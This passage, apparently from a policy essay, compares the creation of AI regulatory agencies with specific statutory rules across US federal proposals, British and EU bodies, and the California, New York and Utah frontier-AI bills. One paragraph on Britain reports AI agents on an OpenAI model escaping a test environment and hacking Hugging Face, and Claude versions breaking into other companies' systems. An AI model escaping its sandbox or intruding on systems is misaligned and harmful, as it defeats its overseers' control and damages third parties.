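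Industry should therefore resist a new agency less than before, but supporters also have less reason to fight for one, so it is unclear whether a bill creating one becomes easier to pass. Firms may also dislike policy swings between administrations. Gorsuch warned that a president could now use several agencies at once against a business that had fallen out of favor. Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term*, a law firm's advice to health companies, takes this danger seriously. A company that plans investments over twenty years might prefer a moderate written rule to an agency whose approach depends on the last election.

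Legislators have also lost some of the concessions they used to trade. For example, the FTC's limit on members from one party gave the minority party a voice inside the commission. A president who can fire the minority's members can leave only his own party's members on the commission, as Trump did.

The Congressional Research Service suggests some replacements, such as requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority for its decisions. The Senate could then stop a commission by refusing to confirm members. But these rules can only prevent action, so they help an industry that fears regulation much more than they help the people who want it.

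Supporters would gain more from provisions that still work under a hostile president. They could write the most important limits and deadlines into the statute, let citizens sue and let states enforce the law. The 2010 Act lets state attorneys general enforce many of its consumer protections, whether or not the bureau brings a case. But an industry can see what to expect from each of these provisions, which is likely to bring back the opposition that a vague mandate might have avoided.

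## 2021 to 2025: First proposals for an AI regulator, and institutes without powers

The first proposals for an American AI regulator were made when Congress could still give a commission some protection from the president. In December 2021 the economist Anton Korinek argued in a Brookings Institution essay that the country needed a new agency for advanced AI. Few members of Congress showed interest until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

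### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. Its chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by complaining that technology had too often outpaced regulation (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Crowell & Moring's *Overview of the First U.S. Senate Hearing on the Oversight of A.I* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new licensing agency, a fixed list of safety standards and independent audits. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, suggested an agency that "issues licenses and takes them away", Altman agreed. Gorrell's *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing* reports that Altman wanted the licenses to cover large developers such as Google and OpenAI but not smaller, open-source ones.

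Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a frequent critic of AI companies, also wanted a regulator and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, both he and Altman would have preferred an international body.

Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for "precision regulation", or rules for how people use AI tools rather than how companies develop them (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Congress would define the riskiest uses and regulate those. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) reports that she told senators existing agencies had already said they could regulate AI in their own fields, and that she did not want to slow action on current risks.

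Montgomery had a point about existing authority. As the AI Now Institute notes, the Federal Trade Commission had explained how its power over unfair and deceptive practices applied to AI, and the FDA had issued guidance on AI in medical devices. A new agency would have to share jurisdiction with them. But neither had a mandate to examine a general-purpose model before anyone used it for a particular purpose, and this gap worried Altman and Marcus.

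The companies' positions matched their businesses fairly well. IBM sold AI tools to other firms and developed few models as large as OpenAI's, though rules on how AI is used could have applied to its customers. Licensing would have burdened OpenAI but might also have kept out competitors, and some critics suspected that OpenAI supported it for that reason. Altman's proposal to exempt small developers only partly counts against that suspicion, because the rivals most able to catch up were large.

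Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency would help. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

Two leading companies disagreed publicly about a new agency at the hearing, but this is weak evidence that such a proposal divides an industry, because neither company was responding to a bill that would have imposed costs on it. The railroads had also asked for a commission before apparently turning against the law that created one. A year after the hearing, OpenAI opposed a binding state bill in California, saying that regulation should come from the federal government.

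### From a licensing body to a testing duty

Two days after the hearing, Senators Michael Bennet of Colorado and Peter Welch of Vermont reintroduced a bill for a federal commission to oversee digital platforms. Bennet had first proposed it in 2022 with social media mainly in mind, and the new version also covered companies whose content comes largely from algorithms. The commission's five members could have written binding rules for some of the richest companies in the country, investigated them and fined them. The bill attracted no Republican sponsor.

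Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation in September 2023. It called for an independent body to audit companies and to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and of AI for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. Hawley had evidently dropped some of his objections to an agency, but the framework also kept his proposal to let people sue AI companies for harm. The senators did not turn the licensing plan into a bill in that Congress.

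An options memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, took up the question of where to put such an authority. SCSP's *Options for an AI Governance Entity* starts from a principle close to IBM's, that government should regulate AI by sector and concentrate on uses with serious consequences. It then compares three locations:

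- **A standalone agency** would collect expertise in one place and catch problems that fall between existing regulators, but would take time and money to set up and might struggle to recruit.
- **An office inside an existing department** would be cheaper and could borrow that department's powers, but might adopt its narrow outlook.
- **An office in the White House** could coordinate the departments from neutral ground, but could not regulate anyone directly.

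The memo does not compare the options' chances in Congress. Those later in the list would probably be easier to create, because a standalone regulator needs a statute, while a president can set up a White House office without a vote. However, a White House office would depend most on other agencies to act.

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It proposed a testing program inside the Department of Energy instead of an independent licensing body. The department already ran powerful supercomputers and had experience with secret research. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the program would have to start within 90 days, and every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part. On request, developers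 would hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers who didn't comply could not release a covered model, even as open source, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

So the sponsors had moved from a new agency that would decide what to require toward a specific rule that an existing department would enforce. They postponed the question of permanent oversight, on which the energy secretary would have to make recommendations within 360 days. The recommended system could include standards and licenses. If tests suggested that AI far beyond human ability was likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options "including potential nationalization".

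Two provisions limited the power the bill would delegate. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a similar provision had already ended the chemical security program in 2023. The secretary could also propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. A numerical threshold in a statute gives companies certainty, but better training methods can produce dangerous models below it. Congress would have had to pass another resolution each time the definition went out of date.

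Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted by Biometric Update, thought testing before release was important but not enough. He also wanted developers to report problems that appeared afterward. The bill provided for annual updates to Congress but no permanent reporting system.

None of these proposals became law, and neither did any other bill to regulate AI in the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024). Some of the failed bills would have created new bodies, and others would have set narrow rules, such as a bipartisan bill to make companies label AI-generated content. The record of that Congress therefore doesn't show that either form is easier to pass.

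The next Congress did pass a specific rule on one use of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. Almost nobody would defend the harm it addressed, and several large technology companies supported it, so its passage is weak evidence about whether Congress would pass a rule on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It is still a clear case of a targeted rule passing when proposals for an agency did not.

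### Institutes without legislation

Meanwhile, governments were setting up AI bodies without asking their legislatures. In November 2023 Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither institute could compel companies to do anything, and both relied on agreements in which developers volunteered their models for testing.

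The United States also adopted a specific rule alongside its institute. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the government had finished writing the detailed reporting regulation. This ended the reporting requirement, but the institute survived.

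In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that innovators would no longer be limited by regulation in the name of national security. CAISI kept testing models under voluntary agreements, with more emphasis on national security risks and foreign competitors. A hostile administration has little reason to close a body that imposes no duties, especially if the administration has its own use for the staff.

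Congress found it hard to write even this body into law. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to give the institute a statutory basis, and more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to act before the end of the year, but it did not. In June 2026 the House science committee tried again with a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorize funding and put the office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

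The 2024 failure complicates the simple view that weak agencies pass easily. The industry was asking for the bill, which created no binding power, but it still needed floor time. The bill was also less urgent because the existing institute could carry on without a statute. Bills with little opposition can die when no one is willing to give them time in a crowded session.

The lack of a statute hurt the institute. CAISI fits Howell and Lewis's description of agencies created by the executive, which tend to be small and under the president's control. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that its officials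 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence.

A statute could have required CAISI to publish its test results, and courts might have enforced that duty. It would not have fully protected CAISI, since the cybersecurity agency CISA had a statute and still lost about a third of its staff.

### Britain's promised bill

Britain has far fewer veto points than the United States, so a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its own bills. Labour won a large majority in July 2024. According to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the party's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans.

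Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that officials were supposed to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024, but it did not appear, and by the spring of 2026 the government had not published a consultation. The delay ran against public opinion. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* cites a YouGov poll in which nearly four in five people supported a British AI regulator and three quarters wanted to give the institute legal powers. Poll respondents rarely have to consider what a regulator would cost, but there was no comparable public demand for the government to hold back.

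Instead, the government built up the institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. By October 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. Companies gave it early access to their models, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

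That access depended on Washington. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On October 12, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the companies and the U.S. government to keep the access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

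Pressure for legislation had grown over the summer. During an internal test, AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that versions of its Claude models had broken into other companies' systems. Members of Parliament then put forward several kinds of measure within three months:

- Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model. The government rejected the idea. A spokesperson told LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", since blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere.
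- Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* thought it unlikely to get far without government support.
- A House of Commons committee recommended a new regulator. In Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its members from three parties listed ten gaps in the British system and observed that the AI Security Institute "is not a regulator".

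The committee wanted the regulator to be separate from the institute, which would keep supplying technical evidence. The Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the regulator's proposed powers, which include pausing risky training, prohibiting the release of a model and suspending services. One advantage of this separation is that companies may cooperate more readily with testers who cannot punish them.

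The government has adopted none of these. In his October statement Narayan said ministers were considering whether the cybersecurity bill should cover AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Around the start of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and £500 million more for testing and cyber defenses. He called for an international agreement on AI safety, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but did not announce an AI bill.

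A few days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained why. He told the BBC that compulsory testing could cost Britain its access to frontier models, and that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having companies and no regulation, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. His argument applies equally to a specific testing duty and to a regulator with the power to impose one. Britain has an institute instead because the argument does not apply to a body that relies on voluntary cooperation.

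British law does contain one wider power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, though they had not used this power by mid-October. Parliament granted it as part of a much larger criminal justice law, so the law's passage is weak evidence of how a separate AI regulator would fare.

### Rules and an office together in the European Union

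The European Union combined regulatory bodies with specific rules in its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. The law bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and sets duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and for developers of general-purpose models.

The Commission had created an AI Office within its own staff in early 2024, by a decision that did not need a vote in the European Parliament. The AI Act then gave the Commission binding power over general-purpose models, which the office exercises on its behalf, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Parliament therefore voted on the powers, but not separately on whether to create the office.

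The hardest bargaining was over those models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which had young AI companies to protect, opposed binding rules for the models and suggested codes of conduct instead. The final text kept the obligations but left much of the detail to a code of practice that the AI Office would organize. The U.S. Congress did something similar for the stock exchanges in 1934, although the European text kept more of the duties in the law itself. It also let the Commission revise the computing threshold for the strictest obligations without new legislation, a power the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not have given the energy secretary.

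Companies then focused on the specific rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. Technical standards that firms needed for compliance were also late. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and the EU has since delayed them. In the same package, the Commission proposed having the AI Office supervise more systems. Some transparency requirements still took effect on August 2, 2026.

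In this case an agency advanced while the rules around it were delayed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the delayed rules covered thousands of firms that use AI in ordinary business, while the AI Office mainly dealt with a handful of large developers. Regulating more firms produces more complaints.

### Kelly's case studies

In *Paths to an AI Agency* (2024), Spencer Kelly examined the origins of the EPA, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and the Federal Communications Commission's Space Bureau, with nine shorter cases in an appendix, to learn how an American AI agency might come about. He concluded that large agencies are harder to create than small ones, however much support they have, and can cause confusion if their scope is unclear. Most agencies come from combining existing offices. Many follow an identifiable crisis, often after years of pressure from a social or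 political movement.

Most of the AI proposals and bodies of this period fit the pattern of combining offices. The American institute began inside a standards agency, and the 2025 bill would have used the Energy Department. The finding about crises also fits the record from the 1929 crash to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

The finding about size is less secure. The EPA and the Department of Homeland Security were both large, and each got through Congress within six months of the president's proposal. The FCC created the Space Bureau in 2023 by reorganizing its own staff, which didn't require a bill. Small agencies are easier to create partly because they often need less new legal power, and we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of legal power with these four cases.

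The main cases are also all agencies that exist. They don't include failed proposals such as the consumer protection agency, which would have been small, so they can't show whether small size helps an agency pass. Kelly wrote the paper as a four-week project for a course on AI governance, and it works better as a set of suggestions than as a test. It also compares agencies only with one another, so it can't show whether an agency passes more easily than a rule.

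### The case for private governance

In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy researcher who soon afterward worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, rejected both Altman's and IBM's answers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that regulating uses can spread paperwork across the economy and still miss the source of a problem. If criminals use an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have to pursue each one, while the developer who could have prevented them may bear no legal responsibility.

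Ball objects to a central regulator because it would let legislators postpone hard choices, the same feature that is supposed to make an agency easier to create. AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and many other professions, and whether to protect them at consumers' expense is a political decision that belongs to legislators. If they leave it to a regulator, a profession might obtain a rule requiring a licensed human to review AI work.

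Ball is less worried that AI companies themselves would capture the agency, because technology firms have seldom lobbied in recent decades for regulation that keeps out competitors. Altman's 2023 request is a counterexample, though it came to nothing. Ball concedes that lobbying would be a problem for any form of regulation, but argues that having a single regulator for a general-purpose technology makes it worse.

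His practical objections concern money, technology and trust. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips had bipartisan support, yet Congress underfunded it and its computers were outdated. Companies might also refuse to share safety information with an official who could use it against them. An industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, had already begun arranging exchanges of safety information.

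Ball proposes that the government authorize several private bodies to set standards and certify developers who choose to join. These bodies would inspect each company as a whole, because its models change too quickly for a fixed threshold to keep up. In return, certified developers would gain protection from tort lawsuits by people injured when customers misuse their models. The bodies would compete, so a poor one could lose clients.

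Competition could also lower standards if developers chose the most lenient certifier. Ball acknowledges this danger and includes safeguards, but they rely on the government to supervise the private bodies, so it would still need some expertise and funding. That supervision could also be timid, as the SEC's supervision of the stock exchanges was after 1934.

The plan would still need a statute, since only legislation can take away people's right to sue. It might be easier to pass than a licensing agency, because developers could choose whether to join and would get legal protection if they did. Trial lawyers, consumer groups and parents whose children an AI product had harmed would be among the opponents, since they would lose from limits on lawsuits. Trial lawyers at least are well organized, so lawmakers who chose private governance would avoid a fight with the AI companies but face one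 over who pays when their products cause harm.

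## 2024 to 2026: State laws on frontier AI

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California and New York have. Their legislatures and Utah's all considered the same basic rule, which would require the largest developers to write plans for preventing a catastrophe and to report serious incidents. The bills differed in how strict the rule was and in who would oversee the companies. In California and New York, the overseer also changed during negotiations, which makes those two states' bills unusually useful for comparing an agency with a rule.

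### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed SB 1047 in 2024, and the state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), 10^26 operations was roughly ten times as much computation as any existing model had used.

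Before training a covered model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down and adopt a written safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model would have to verify their customers' identities.

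Wiener's bill would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review the companies' annual certifications, issue guidance and charge fees to cover its costs. In June 2024 the Assembly committee expanded the Division's powers. It would accredit private auditors, whose approval developers would need from 2028, and from 2027 it could change the computing threshold that decided which models the law covered. Because the Division could now influence both whom the state regulated and how strictly, the committee placed it under a five-member board, with one seat for the AI industry and one for open-source developers.

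The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The committee listed 19 organizations against it, led by the state Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups. The opponents included the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association, neither of which had an obvious stake in AI. The stock exchange bill of 1934 had also attracted opponents with no obvious stake in it.

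### Why the Division disappeared

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, asking for the Division's removal and saying it would not support the bill as it stood. The company argued that the Division had a "broad yet vague" mandate and would have no experience of building frontier models. It also argued that the Division's decisions might depend on its political agenda, and that the resulting harm could reach startups and independent developers as well as large companies.

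Anthropic instead wanted each company to publish a safety plan of its own design. For the most part, the state would punish companies only for having no plan or for lying about it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. An existing department could raise the computing threshold, so that the law covered fewer models, but could not lower it.

The stock exchanges had asked for the opposite in 1934, preferring a commission's discretion to fixed rules, but Anthropic faced a general duty that an agency might interpret strictly. Both the exchanges and Anthropic asked for the kind of law that left more of the decisions to them.

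On August 15 Wiener dropped the Division from the bill. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, says this was a response to unnamed "stakeholders who worried about excessive institutional overhead". Anthropic's earlier request was probably important to the decision, though the Chamber of Commerce and others had also complained about the uncertainty the bill would create. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the legislature had adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others.

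Wiener transferred the Division's main tasks, including responsibility for the threshold, safety guidance and oversight of auditors, to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. He kept the board to supervise that work but expanded it from five members to nine. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Division could only have issued guidance to them. Anthropic noticed this change and worried that the new arrangement was ambiguous.

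The rules also became milder. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and they would face fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

Anthropic softened its opposition after Wiener removed the Division. It now thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. But House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on August 19 that substantial problems remained, and CalMatters (2024) reported that Meta still expected the bill to stifle AI development in the state. Wiener made several changes at once, including weaker penalties, so we cannot tell how much of Anthropic's shift was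 due to the agency's removal.

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41 to 9, while *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave it as 49 to 15. The counts probably differ because Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call. By then, the bill's supporters included Elon Musk and two of the most cited AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

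### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his message, Newsom (2024) mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only to describe the bill, and did not criticize the board. He objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it for something risky. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep pace with the technology.

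Some of these objections were arguments for giving an agency more discretion. The final text let the Government Operations Agency update the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum training cost, so the agency could not have regulated a cheap but dangerous model. European regulators can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. A stronger version of the Division could have had the same power, but the industry would surely have fought it harder.

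Newsom's veto message was a public justification, so he may not have listed every pressure on him. He noted in it that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so California was enacting targeted AI rules easily while he blocked a broad one.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to study the problem. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency about companies' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote the recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the first one.

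California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

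All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not ban risky releases, require shutdown controls or make developers hire auditors.

California's SB 53 did not create a new regulator. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the attorney general enforces the law, and the Department of Technology recommends updates each year. The only new body is a temporary group that will plan a public computing cluster and dissolve when it delivers its report. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

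The legislature also removed powers that earlier versions gave officials. Wiener had proposed letting the attorney general change, by regulation, which developers the law covered. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature has to enact it. A requirement for independent audits was added in July 2025 and removed by September, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI bills by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

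The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, but that vote is weak evidence of support for the final law, because the Assembly later added the duties to publish plans and report incidents. The Assembly passed the amended bill on September 12 by a provisional count of 45 to 7 (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). The Senate accepted the changes the next day, apparently by 29 to 8 (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*).

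The number of opposing organizations had fallen from 19 to eight, all of which had also objected to SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups still opposed the bill, but the land title and barricade associations, the insurers and the fuel retailers had dropped out. Unions, the state Democratic Party and the University of California supported the bill.

Narrower coverage probably explains this better than the lack of a regulator. Most businesses could tell from the $500 million revenue threshold that the main duties would never apply to them, while SB 1047 also covered computing providers and left part of its coverage to later regulations.

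Although the law created no new agency, the state's Justice Department expected to need eight more staff, at about $2 million a year. It said it could not carry out the law without extra money. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York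 Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists an annual independent audit among its duties. The attorney general would have enforced the bill.

Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken New York's RAISE Act. The bill's sponsors, who had an interest in making their opponents look formidable, say these groups spent millions. Under the resulting deal, Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the legislature agreed to pass her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). She signed it a week after President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law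 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The amended duties are close to California's. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, but the amendments removed the ban on risky releases and the compulsory audit. Fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, a tenth of the original amounts. The law is still stricter than California's in some respects. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), it requires more detailed plans and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

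The law gained a regulator as its duties became lighter. The companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, instead of to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can make rules, charge developers fees to fund itself and publish an annual report on AI safety. The attorney general can still sue violators, according to Government Technology. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the department can now regulate large AI developers with no connection to finance.

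### Did New York trade the rules for the office?

The timing suggests that the office was traded for milder rules. The legislature had passed strict rules without an office, and the same deal with the governor that relaxed them also added the office. The sponsors lost the release ban, the audit and most of the fines, but they could present the office as something that California's law lacked.

The public record does not show that anyone offered the office in return for the rules. Hochul's stated aims were clarity and consistency with California, and neither required a new office. She may also have wanted the control it gave her. New York's attorney general is elected separately, while the governor appoints the head of the Department of Financial Services, so moving oversight from the attorney general to the department gave Hochul and her successors more control over how the state treats AI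 companies. If the sponsors wanted a specialist regulator and Hochul wanted control, they could both have favored the office without a trade.

If it was a trade, supporters of regulation gave up a lot. The office can spell out what a safety plan must contain, but it probably cannot restore the ban on risky releases or the higher fines, because the legislature removed them from the statute. The office could still become more valuable over time, because it can issue a rule when new dangers appear without waiting for a bill. No California official can do that under SB 53.

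The companies' position is also harder to interpret than in California. In 2024 Anthropic feared an agency with wide latitude to set standards under a strict statute. By the time New York added its office, the statute had become mild and California required much the same plans, so the office could do less harm to a company already complying there. This fits the condition that firms tolerate an agency more easily when they can bear the worst it might do.

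### Utah's HB 286

In 2026, Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former sales manager at Google, proposed HB 286, a bill much like California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan. Those that also ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach would have needed a separate plan to protect children.

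Companies would have had to report incidents within 15 days to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which already existed. Whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue.

A state House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate.

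The letter rejected the bill as a whole, so adding or removing an agency would hardly have saved it. The bill's duties were about as mild as those in SB 53, which Newsom had signed five months earlier. The Trump administration objected to states regulating AI developers at all, and a Republican majority leader had more reason to listen to it than California legislators did. Republican voters do not seem to have minded Fiefia's bill much. In June he challenged a sitting state senator in the party's primary and won 69.5 percent of the vote, though many other things affect a primary.

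### Comparing the bills

The table includes the earlier versions of the California and New York bills, because the changes between versions are as informative as the results.

| Bill | Main duties | Oversight | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Safety protocol, shutdown controls, audits, ban on risky releases | New Frontier Model Division under a board | Up to 10 percent of development cost, then 30 percent | Senate had passed the bill 32–1, later amended |
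| SB 1047, final | Similar, with a "reasonable care" standard | New board, existing agency and attorney general | Same percentages of computing cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | Passed both chambers, vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety plan, incident reports | Existing offices | Up to $1 million | Enacted, Assembly 45–7 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Safety protocol, audit, ban on risky releases | Attorney general | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Passed both chambers, signed on condition of changes |
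| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Published safety plan, incident reports | New office in an existing department | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | Published safety plan, child protection plan, incident reports | Existing office | Whistleblowers could sue | Approved by a House committee, died in the Senate |

Whether a bill created a new body did not determine whether it became law. The final versions of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both provided for one, but SB 1047 failed and the RAISE Act became law. SB 53 and HB 286 did not, and SB 53 became law while HB 286 failed.

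A bill's strictness predicts whether it passed better than whether it created an agency or set specific rules. CSIS concludes that the states' most demanding proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act both banned risky releases, and neither governor accepted that ban. But Utah's mild bill failed too, so it also mattered whether someone with the power to block a bill opposed it.

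California is the strongest evidence against the view that an agency is easier to pass than rules. Wiener's bill contained both, and he gave up most of the agency when he needed votes. New York added an office, but only after both chambers had passed the rules, so the office cannot have helped the bill through the legislature. At most, it made the weaker deal more acceptable to the sponsors.

Four bills from three states cannot settle whether an agency or a specific rule is easier to pass. They are not independent tests, because Wiener wrote SB 53 in response to the veto and Hochul modelled her changes on SB 53. All four contained a rule, so no legislature chose between a rule and an agency that would write the rules later. State legislatures also lack the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold. The hardest obstacle in California and New York was a governor from the sponsors' own party, so these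 cases are a poor guide to what 60 senators would accept.

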